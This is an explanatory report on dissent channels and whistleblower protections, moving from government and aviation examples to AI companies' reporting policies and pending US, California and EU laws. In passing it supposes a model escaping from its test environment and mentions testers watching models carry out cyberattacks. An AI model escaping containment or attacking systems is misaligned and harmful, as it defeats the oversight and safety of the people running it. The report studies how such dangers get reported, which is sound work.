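A government or company that wants to hear its engineers' concerns can set up a dissent channel, a formal route for disagreement that bypasses the normal chain of command. It may be a telephone hotline, a mailbox whose messages a minister must answer, or a military unit assigned to challenge the views of others. Having a channel proves little, because US law has required public companies to take anonymous complaints since 2002. A channel is better judged by whether people use it, whether their messages reach someone with the power to act, whether decisions have changed as a result, and whether the people who used it came to any harm.

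Whether a message changed a decision is the hardest of these questions to answer, because leaders may already have been about to change course. Not every message should change a decision, and a channel also works if a competent person with no stake in the answer examines an objection and rejects it.

### Writing to the Secretary of State

The US State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of anger over the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, when the letter leaked, President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers. The department kept them on, and in February 1971 it told its officers that they could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty".

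Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, tested this promise two months later. Pakistan's army was killing civilians in what is now Bangladesh, and Blood let his staff send Washington a telegram condemning American silence about it. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger went on supporting Pakistan and had Blood recalled, which held back his career for years. But the telegram won sympathy inside the department, and Berndt and Holzer credit it with helping to create the formal channel in 1972.

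Under the State Department's rules, a dissent message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, who pass it to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. The staff must acknowledge it within two working days and normally send a full reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid reprisals. They also let employees send a message without anyone's approval, and this provision was still in the department's manual this January (State Department, 2026).

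The department's retired files hold 404 messages, and staff sent almost nine a year on average between 1972 and 2017. That is very few for an organisation with thousands of diplomats, although most disagreement takes place in ordinary meetings and memos. Use of the channel seems to have depended on who was in charge. It peaked in 1977 under President Carter, with 33 messages by Berndt and Holzer's count and 28 by an older one. Early in the Reagan administration the total fell to five in a year, and many officers said they were afraid to use the channel, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. The department still promised to protect officers who used it, but they apparently paid more attention to the attitude of those in charge.

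Two later messages became public because someone leaked them. One, from June 2016, came from 51 diplomats who called for air strikes on the Syrian government. John Kerry, the Secretary of State, met some of them, but President Obama did not order the strikes. He may have been right, since Russian forces were in Syria and strikes could have started a wider war.

On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned in a cable that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that the Afghan army might collapse soon after American troops left. They asked the State Department to speed up the evacuation. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told Congress that he had read the cable and replied to it. He said that it had not predicted a collapse before the troops left, and that the department was already doing some of what it recommended. The White House announced evacuation flights for Afghan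 interpreters the next day, too soon for the cable to have caused them. Kabul fell on 15 August. Thirty working days from the cable would have been 24 August, so even a reply within the normal timetable could have come too late.

In both cases the message reached the top, and nobody has reported that the signers suffered for it. Whether either message changed anything is much less clear. Berndt and Holzer insist that the channel has an impact, and write that recent messages have led to new policies. But they give no examples because those messages are classified, and Holzer used to help run the channel. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* notes that outsiders find it difficult even to count the messages.

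The channel may also serve leaders by keeping disagreement out of the newspapers. The first instructions, in November 1971, stressed that dissent should stay "in-house", at least at first. The chair of a group of younger officers objected that the department did not have to act on what it received, which is partly why the 1972 rules made one office responsible for responding. According to a harsher account in the Foreign Service Journal (2011), the Nixon administration advertised the channel as a way to give junior diplomats more influence because it wanted to improve its own reputation. The administration could have had both motives. A diplomat who gets a thoughtful private reply may feel less need to call a reporter, even if the policy doesn't change.

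### Disputing a decision at the nuclear regulator

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who thinks the agency got a safety decision wrong can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of three people who were not involved in the decision examines the case, and the employee can propose names for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's top official and can ask the agency to publish the case file.

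Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file only a handful of formal dissents a year, so each one gets a lot of attention. In the 1990s an NRC engineer, Joram Hopenfeld, argued that the agency was too lax about cracks in the thin tubes that separate a reactor's radioactive water from the clean water that drives its turbines. In 2000 the agency had its independent advisory committee review his dissent. The committee did not think that plants had to stop using the disputed repair rules, but it agreed that several of Hopenfeld's points deserved more research, and the agency added them to its plans. This was a partial success that took most of a decade, and a tube failure at the Indian Point plant in February 2000 may also have contributed to it.

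In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal. No earthquake has damaged the plant since, but that does not settle who was right.

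This design's main weakness is that the agency's own managers make the final decision. The protection is also imperfect, as an internal NRC study in 2018 described staff who believed they had suffered for disagreeing. A related procedure may be more useful for urgent matters. Employees who work on a document can formally refuse to concur with it while it is still a draft, and the manager who has to sign it must answer their reasons before the decision takes effect.

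### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own crews, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report such near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. The following year the FAA handed the job to NASA, which knows about aircraft but has no power over pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but does not see who has reported what.

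A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on it. Analysts may telephone for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person, return the slip with the name on it, and put the rest in a public database. In exchange, the FAA will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence for an accidental violation, provided they filed within ten days and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded, and the FAA can still record that a violation took place.

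People use this system far more. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and recently about 100,000 a year. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The immunity explains part of the volume, since it gives a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude a selfish reason to report it. It also makes the number of reports about a problem a poor guide to how common the problem is.

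The system is less effective at changing decisions, because NASA can alert the FAA or a manufacturer but can't order either to act. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport for years before January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. The reports were in a public database, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

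Most people who write to NASA also have an easier task than a dissenter at an AI company, because they describe their own slip or a confusing chart and seldom accuse a boss of making the wrong choice. NASA's reporting system is good evidence that people will report danger in huge numbers when doing so is safe and worthwhile for them, but weaker evidence that they would report a chief executive.

### Officers whose job is to disagree

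Israeli military intelligence took a different approach after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. In the days before the war, a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, had written two papers arguing that an Egyptian exercise might be cover for an attack. His superior left them out of the reports sent up the chain of command.

Military intelligence later set up a small unit to act as devil's advocate. According to Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, experienced officers in the unit criticise the division's assessments and write papers arguing the opposite. These papers go straight to the head of military intelligence and to the main political and military decision-makers. Another reform allowed analysts of any rank to write memos setting out a different opinion.

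On 7 October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people in an attack on Israel. The New York Times reported that November that, more than a year before the attack, Israel had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages for a very similar one. In July 2023 an analyst at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had just rehearsed something close to the plan. A colonel praised the analyst's work but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and advised waiting patiently. The analyst replied, insisting it was a plan for starting a war. Soldiers who watched the Gaza fence on cameras said after the attack that commanders had ignored their reports as well.

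The analyst gave the warning clearly and in writing, and the colonel heard it and disagreed, so neither self-censorship nor the lack of a dissent channel explains his response. Senior officers believed that Hamas did not want a war and could not carry out such a plan, and they interpreted the rehearsal accordingly. It isn't clear how high the warning went. A unit that writes contrary papers can help only if its readers are willing to give up a belief that has served them well. Readers who get contrary papers on every subject may also learn to skim them.

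The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested a possible reason why such units disappoint. In an experiment she published with Keith Brown and John Rogers in 2001, one member of each group argued against the majority. In some groups this person appeared sincere. In others, everyone knew that the experimenters had assigned the person to play devil's advocate, though groups differed in what they knew about the person's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Nemeth suspects that having a devil's advocate lets a group feel it has considered the other side.

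Assigned critics can still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. Nemeth compared role-players with sincere dissenters, but most organisations have to choose between a role-player and no critic at all. Nemeth also studied short discussions among people with nothing at stake, and counted ideas rather than tracking how decisions turned out.

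Assigning someone the role of critic protects them, since nobody can blame them for doing their job, but it also gives listeners a reason to discount the criticism. Someone who volunteers a sincere objection is more persuasive but more exposed to retaliation. A company could get some of the protection and some of the persuasiveness by finding out who actually doubts that a model is safe and formally assigning that person to argue the case.

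### What two million hotline reports show

Most companies rely on a hotline or website run by an outside firm. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 US public companies, using records from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of these systems.

| Subject of report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
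| Personnel matters, such as harassment or discrimination | 54.9% |
| Business integrity, such as bribery or false records | 15.7% |
| Misuse of company assets | 11.8% |
| Workplace safety | 8.1% |
| Accounting and finance | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | 8.7% |

Congress required these hotlines because of accounting scandals. Employees used them, but fewer than one report in a hundred concerned accounting. An AI company's hotline might likewise receive hundreds of complaints about managers and very few about models.

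Companies whose staff made more internal reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of this research and gives figures for lawsuits. A one standard deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system (roughly the difference between an average company and one that used it more than five-sixths of the others did) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

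This finding contradicts many managers' fear that a busy hotline is the sign of a bad company. If serious misconduct produced both reports and lawsuits, the two should rise together. Stubben and Welch think hotlines help managers deal with problems before they grow. They found no sign that companies with busier hotlines had more reports made to regulators.

But good management could produce the same pattern even if the hotlines had no effect. Suppose that half of all companies are well run, receive 20 reports a year and face four lawsuits, while the other half are badly run, receive five reports and face eight lawsuits. Companies with more reports would then have fewer lawsuits, even if managers ignored every report. The study contains hints of this. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance or more questionable accounts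 used theirs less. The researchers controlled for the differences they could measure, but nobody can measure everything that makes a company well run. They also could not read the reports, so they could not check whether a particular warning had prevented a lawsuit.

Some whistleblowing hotlines barely function. When the Harvard researcher Eugene Soltes tested a number of them, he found disconnected telephone lines, emails that bounced and web links to the wrong page. One person who answered the phone did not know the number was a hotline.

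### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page version. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI employees, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly follows eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way.

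The policy now has a separate category for AI safety concerns, with examples such as unsafe outputs and breaches of OpenAI's safety framework. Experts and senior leaders review these concerns, and sometimes a board committee does. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it also promises to check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive any frontier company had published, but found that it had no right of appeal and no separate route for a complaint about a senior leader.

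Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that other misconduct is left to internal policies that Anthropic has not released. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, the same firm that supplied the hotline data. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help staff who are not yet sure enough to accuse anyone. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic also has an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

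An Anthropic employee who thinks a model is too dangerous may have a better opportunity to object when the company drafts a risk report. Anthropic's framework promises a report every three to six months and says the company will ask staff to criticise each draft. The criticism goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. This resembles the non-concurrence procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because the objection accompanies the decision. However, the board and the trust normally see the criticism only after the two executives have approved the report. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers already pose.

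The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. An employee who believes that a release broke the rules may therefore have to report it to the person who approved it. Meta is creating a similar problem. It told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks and regularly grades AI companies, that it was writing a procedure for reports of catastrophic risk (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). These reports will go to an internal governance group, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer, who presumably wants Meta's models released on time.

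Meta shares its full whistleblowing policy only with its own personnel. Google DeepMind has no public policy either, and relies on Google's code of conduct, in which Google lists places to take a concern and promises not to retaliate. Microsoft lets employees raise concerns about its AI framework through its ordinary channels, anonymously if they wish.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It counts risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up, as part of governance. The median company scored 20% for governance, but one that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75%. More than half scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having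 an executive in charge of risk was also zero. It is hard to say who in such a company would be responsible for acting on a warning. The study measures written commitments, so a company with a healthy culture would still score badly if it had put little in writing.

### Good scores for policies that nobody has tested

The Future of Life Institute also scores whistleblowing policies, using 29 items. It gives no credit where it finds no information.

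| Company | November 2025 (out of 10) | July 2026 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The earlier column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Four companies improved within eight months, although a company can raise its score just by disclosing more about an old policy. Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because assessors can disagree about the same company. The institute gave OpenAI no points for letting an anonymous reporter exchange messages with investigators, but AIWI had listed this as a strength of OpenAI's 2024 policy. On complaints against executives, the institute gave OpenAI full marks, while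 AIWI found a gap.

The nine companies scored best on offering several ways to report and on covering AI risks, and worst on what happens after someone reports. Only Google got any credit for a right to appeal. All nine scored zero on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation.

A high score also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta scored 6 out of 10 for protecting whistleblowers while it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator's order exposes her to a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute's reviewers noted that the companies' records did not match their policies at Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. OpenAI's staff have since had the dismissals of October 2026 to consider as well as the company's 13-page policy.

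All nine companies also scored zero for measuring whether their systems work, which would involve tracking how many reports they receive, how long investigations take, what they decide, and how many people suffer retaliation for reporting. So the public can't answer any of these four questions. According to press reports, the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring wrote directly to executives, so we can't judge the hotline from their case.

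Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen release yearly whistleblowing statistics, so publishing such figures is possible. A company-wide total would be of limited use unless it separated warnings about AI from complaints about expenses. The institute also suggests measuring whether at least 70% of staff agree, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. AIWI asked for much less when it campaigned for AI companies to publish their policies, but one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. AIWI has not named the company.

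AIWI has also studied six publicly known whistleblowers, including an employee whom Google pushed out after executives blocked a publication. It found that all six tried internal channels before going outside, and that the company eventually changed something in each case. This suggests that the internal channel alone was not enough. But people who get what they want internally have no reason to go public, so they would not be among the six.

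AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites research showing that more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. The advice is sensible, but the figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous. If 95 out of 100 whistleblowers report internally first, they will make up about 95% of the retaliation cases even when everyone faces the same risk.

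### Features of the channels that worked

The aviation system has the best record of being used and of protecting the people who report, and the NRC's has influenced policy in at least one documented case. In both, someone other than the original decision-maker examines the report. NASA, which receives the aviation reports, doesn't run an airline and can't revoke licences, and the NRC's panel excludes people who worked on the disputed decision. An AI company could copy this by sending safety reports to a board committee or an outside body rather than to an executive who approves releases.

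Pilots also receive their protection automatically. A pilot who files in time and meets the conditions will not lose a licence, and does not have to prove anything about the FAA's motives. AI companies promise not to retaliate, which leaves a dismissed employee to show that the dismissal was a punishment. An equivalent of the pilots' immunity is difficult to design for someone who has done nothing wrong. A company might, for example, require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has filed a safety report in the past year. That would give some protection to an underperforming employee who files a report to avoid being fired, which may be an acceptable drawback.

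Anonymity is the other common form of protection. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends it for a government office that would receive reports about AI. The paper's cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. NASA relies on confidentiality instead, so its analysts can call the people who file reports and ask them questions.

The State Department and the NRC both have to answer dissenters. A written reply makes someone give reasons and leaves a record that others can check, but it has to come before the decision to affect it. A deadline that is reasonable for ordinary policy can be useless in a crisis, as with the Kabul cable, and 30 days is a long time at a company that may release a model within a week. Formal non-concurrence avoids this problem because the decision cannot go ahead until the manager has dealt with the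 objection.

There is little evidence that any one of these features matters. Aviation combined confidentiality, immunity and an independent receiver, so its success cannot be attributed to any one of them. The change from the FAA to NASA as the receiver of reports comes closest to a test, but it concerned pilots' trust more than the effect on safety. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but better engines, radar and training all contributed. The case studies are also limited, because researchers can find people who reported and were ignored much more easily than people who looked at the channel and decided to keep quiet.

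A company could cheaply test whether its channel gets warnings to the board. It could ask an outsider to submit a few realistic warnings, without telling the staff who handle them that they are tests, and record how long each took to reach a director and how much of the original wording remained. It could also randomly assign offices to one of two versions of the channel and compare how many real concerns each version received. No AI company has published the results of either test.

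## Legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers

An AI company that promises not to retaliate against whistleblowers also decides whether it has kept that promise. A whistleblower law lets a dismissed employee take the dispute to a court or a government department. But most American law on whistleblowers in private companies protects reports of lawbreaking, and a company can build a dangerous AI model without breaking any law, so an employee who reports the danger may not be protected.

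### Dangers that are not illegal

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Congress has passed separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about an unsafe model usually falls outside all of them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If an OpenAI employee had seen beforehand that a model might escape from its test and had told a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person.

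The legal think tank LawAI considers California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. It protects employees who reasonably believe their employer has broken a law, so it gives little protection to a tester who can't name one.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, may also protect AI employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it may cover those at publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders or a breach of securities rules. An employee could use it if the company told investors that a model was safe while its own tests showed otherwise. But a company that openly tells investors its product might kill everyone has not deceived them, so an employee who reports that danger may not be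 covered.

Federal employees have had better protection for decades. They may also report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. To decide whether a danger qualifies, judges consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that often only two officers were patrolling a busy parkway that needed four, and that accidents had increased. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that this was the kind of danger the law covers, and Chambers got her job back in 2011, seven years after losing it.

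Whether an AI warning passes this test could depend on how definite it is. A tester who has watched a model carry out a particular cyberattack can point to something specific, but a researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast probably can't, even if the worry concerns a far greater harm.

### What the laws and bills cover

| Law or bill | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
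|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (US, in force) | Most federal employees, but not those of intelligence agencies | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Anyone, unless the information is classified or a law makes it secret | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate; large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel | A lawsuit, with early court orders and legal fees |
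| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the defence bill amendment based on it (US, proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, or colleagues able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
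| Great American AI Act (US, draft) | People who build frontier AI | Misconduct they reasonably believe has happened | Recipients inside and outside the company | Access to the courts despite an arbitration clause |
| New York Labor Law (in force) | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
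| EU whistleblower directive (applied to the AI Act since August 2026) | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Compensation and interim relief, under each country's law |

SB 53 followed a recommendation by Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted clear whistleblower protection because AI companies publish so little. Its wording resembles the federal test, but its threshold is much higher: a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a test shows that a model could help criminals shut down a group of hospitals, killing perhaps a dozen people and causing $200 million in damage. That danger would fall below SB 53's threshold, even though most people would call it substantial and specific.

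The job requirement excludes more people. If a safety tester and a product engineer read the same alarming result and both tell the Attorney General, only the tester can rely on SB 53's protection for warnings of danger. The engineer would have to use the general statute and argue that the company had broken a law. SB 53 has made that easier, because it legally requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

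New York's law has neither limit and covers all industries, though much of the work on frontier AI takes place in California.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects only reports of breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A company that ignores a serious danger has therefore probably broken the law, and the directive would then cover an employee who reports it. The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once employees show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The EU's AI Office accepts reports from anywhere, but an engineer in San Francisco would find it hard to enforce a European right against an American employer.

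### What the federal bill would change

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill most of the gap for American employees. The bill would require an employee to reasonably believe that the danger existed, but not to prove it. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the standard as good faith, but the bill would not cover a sincere belief without reasonable grounds.

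The bill defines the reportable wrong as a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete these words, which they say no other federal whistleblower law uses. A company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protected complaint. Gitau and colleagues probably overstate the burden on employees, since a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate should be enough for protection. But read literally, the bill also protects an engineer's first warning to a manager about a bad test result less well than a later one, because nobody has yet had a chance to respond.

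The bill would also have given little help in some of the disputes at OpenAI. It covers security lapses, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies, but he sent the memo to board members. The bill protects reports to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can act, and a court would have to decide whether an outside director counts. It would not have protected Aschenbrenner for sharing his other paper with outside researchers. It also would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, which is neither a regulator nor part of OpenAI.

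METR's staff would have little protection either. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so if an outside evaluator finds that a company has misreported its tests, the bill does not protect the evaluator from retaliation by that company. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. Congress made a similar change when it protected federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing.

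The bill's sponsors were especially concerned about contracts. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage reports to the government. The bill prevents such agreements from taking away an employee's rights, but this helps only people who know that their contract is unenforceable and are willing to test it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has a stronger rule that forbids companies to impede reports. The SEC can act against a contract even if no employee has challenged it, and Gitau and colleagues want the same for AI.

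They also want protection for foreign staff, whose visas often depend on their employer. An employee whose visa was at risk because of retaliation could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Without that permission, the employee might have to leave the country after two months, and winning the job back four years later would be of little use.

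Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows six years for going to court, but its procedure for complaints to the department comes from an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to complain. The six years may therefore help only employees who met the 90-day deadline.

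### Stuck behind a war and a voting bill

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. The law firm Fisher Phillips names Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the main sponsor of the House version. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally treats as a bill it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

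The defence bill then ran into trouble for unrelated reasons. In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version to protest against the war in Iran. A week later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, and its leaders arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

Obernolte also worked on the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues think its whistleblower terms are a step forward, though a smaller one than the Senate bill. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. If that included SB 53's employee protections, California's safety testers would have to rely on whatever Congress put in their place. A coalition of whistleblower groups had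 already written in December 2025 to support the Senate bill and oppose federal preemption.

All of these were still proposals in August 2026. Any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Who wins a retaliation claim

When Sarbanes-Oxley passed, scholars praised its whistleblower protections as among the strongest in the world. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions that the Department of Labor made on retaliation claims in the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to a judge.

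Moberly found that officials read the law narrowly, and in some cases misapplied it, to the employees' disadvantage, though many of the claims may also have been weak. Gitau and colleagues add that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary and not for the listed company. Congress closed that loophole in 2010.

Moberly's figures probably understate what employees gained, because settlements do not count as wins and companies have the most reason to settle the strongest claims. The figures still show why definitions matter. An official who would dismiss a claim because the employee worked for the wrong subsidiary would presumably also dismiss one because the company had responded "appropriately", or because a tester's job description did not mention critical safety incidents.

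California has tried to make retaliation easier to prove under its general statute. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule in the federal bill. It would help an employee fired a week after a report, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days had passed.

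### Whether money brings out more reports

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly because they had exposed the fraud.

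In a study limited to frauds that had been exposed, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of those in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. They attribute much of the difference to financial rewards. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15 to 30%. Healthcare companies bill the government constantly, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a reward. Healthcare also differs in other ways. For example, a billing clerk may find it easier to spot a false invoice than an engineer would to spot false accounts.

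A later study is better at separating the effect of money from the effect of the industry. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied False Claims Act lawsuits, using differences between federal appeals courts that made a large payout more likely in some places than in others. Where employees could expect more money, they filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated these suits for longer, and joined and settled a larger share of them. This suggests that money did not mainly attract opportunists, since that should have lowered the share of suits worth joining.

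In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) also tested whether people report more when losing a job costs them less. American states set their own unemployment benefits and change them at different times. When benefits rose, employees made more complaints to the government about workplace safety. Nobody had promised them anything for complaining, so softening the consequences of dismissal seems to have been enough. For most AI researchers, unemployment pay would be trivial compared with the shares they could lose.

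None of the laws and bills in the table pays whistleblowers for a successful report. Beri and Baker recommend that a government office for AI whistleblowers do so. Their model is the SEC's programme, which pays 10 to 30% of the penalty that results from a tip, but they suggest a higher share for AI because an employee may be giving up an unusually lucrative career. Like the older whistleblower laws, however, this kind of reward doesn't cover dangers that break no law, because they lead to no penalty.

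### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker also studied what happens to people who come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one.

Seventeen of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and another three may have (57 to 67%). Between 20 and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57%, but helped those of 17 to 30%. Half made their first report inside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and 27% partly for money.

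Only four whistleblowers (13%) tried to stay anonymous. All four succeeded at first, but two were later identified. Beri and Baker point out that well-known cases are less likely to involve an anonymous whistleblower, partly because a named one makes a better story. They also suspect that many were too distressed to plan carefully, so they don't conclude that whistleblowers dislike anonymity.

They acknowledge a more basic flaw in the sample, which includes only people whose reports succeeded. Ideally they would have compared these people with others whose reports achieved nothing and with those who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, but such cases rarely become public. To compensate, they recorded earlier failed attempts by the same whistleblowers and noted what was known about colleagues who had stayed silent. They also acknowledge that 30 cases is few.

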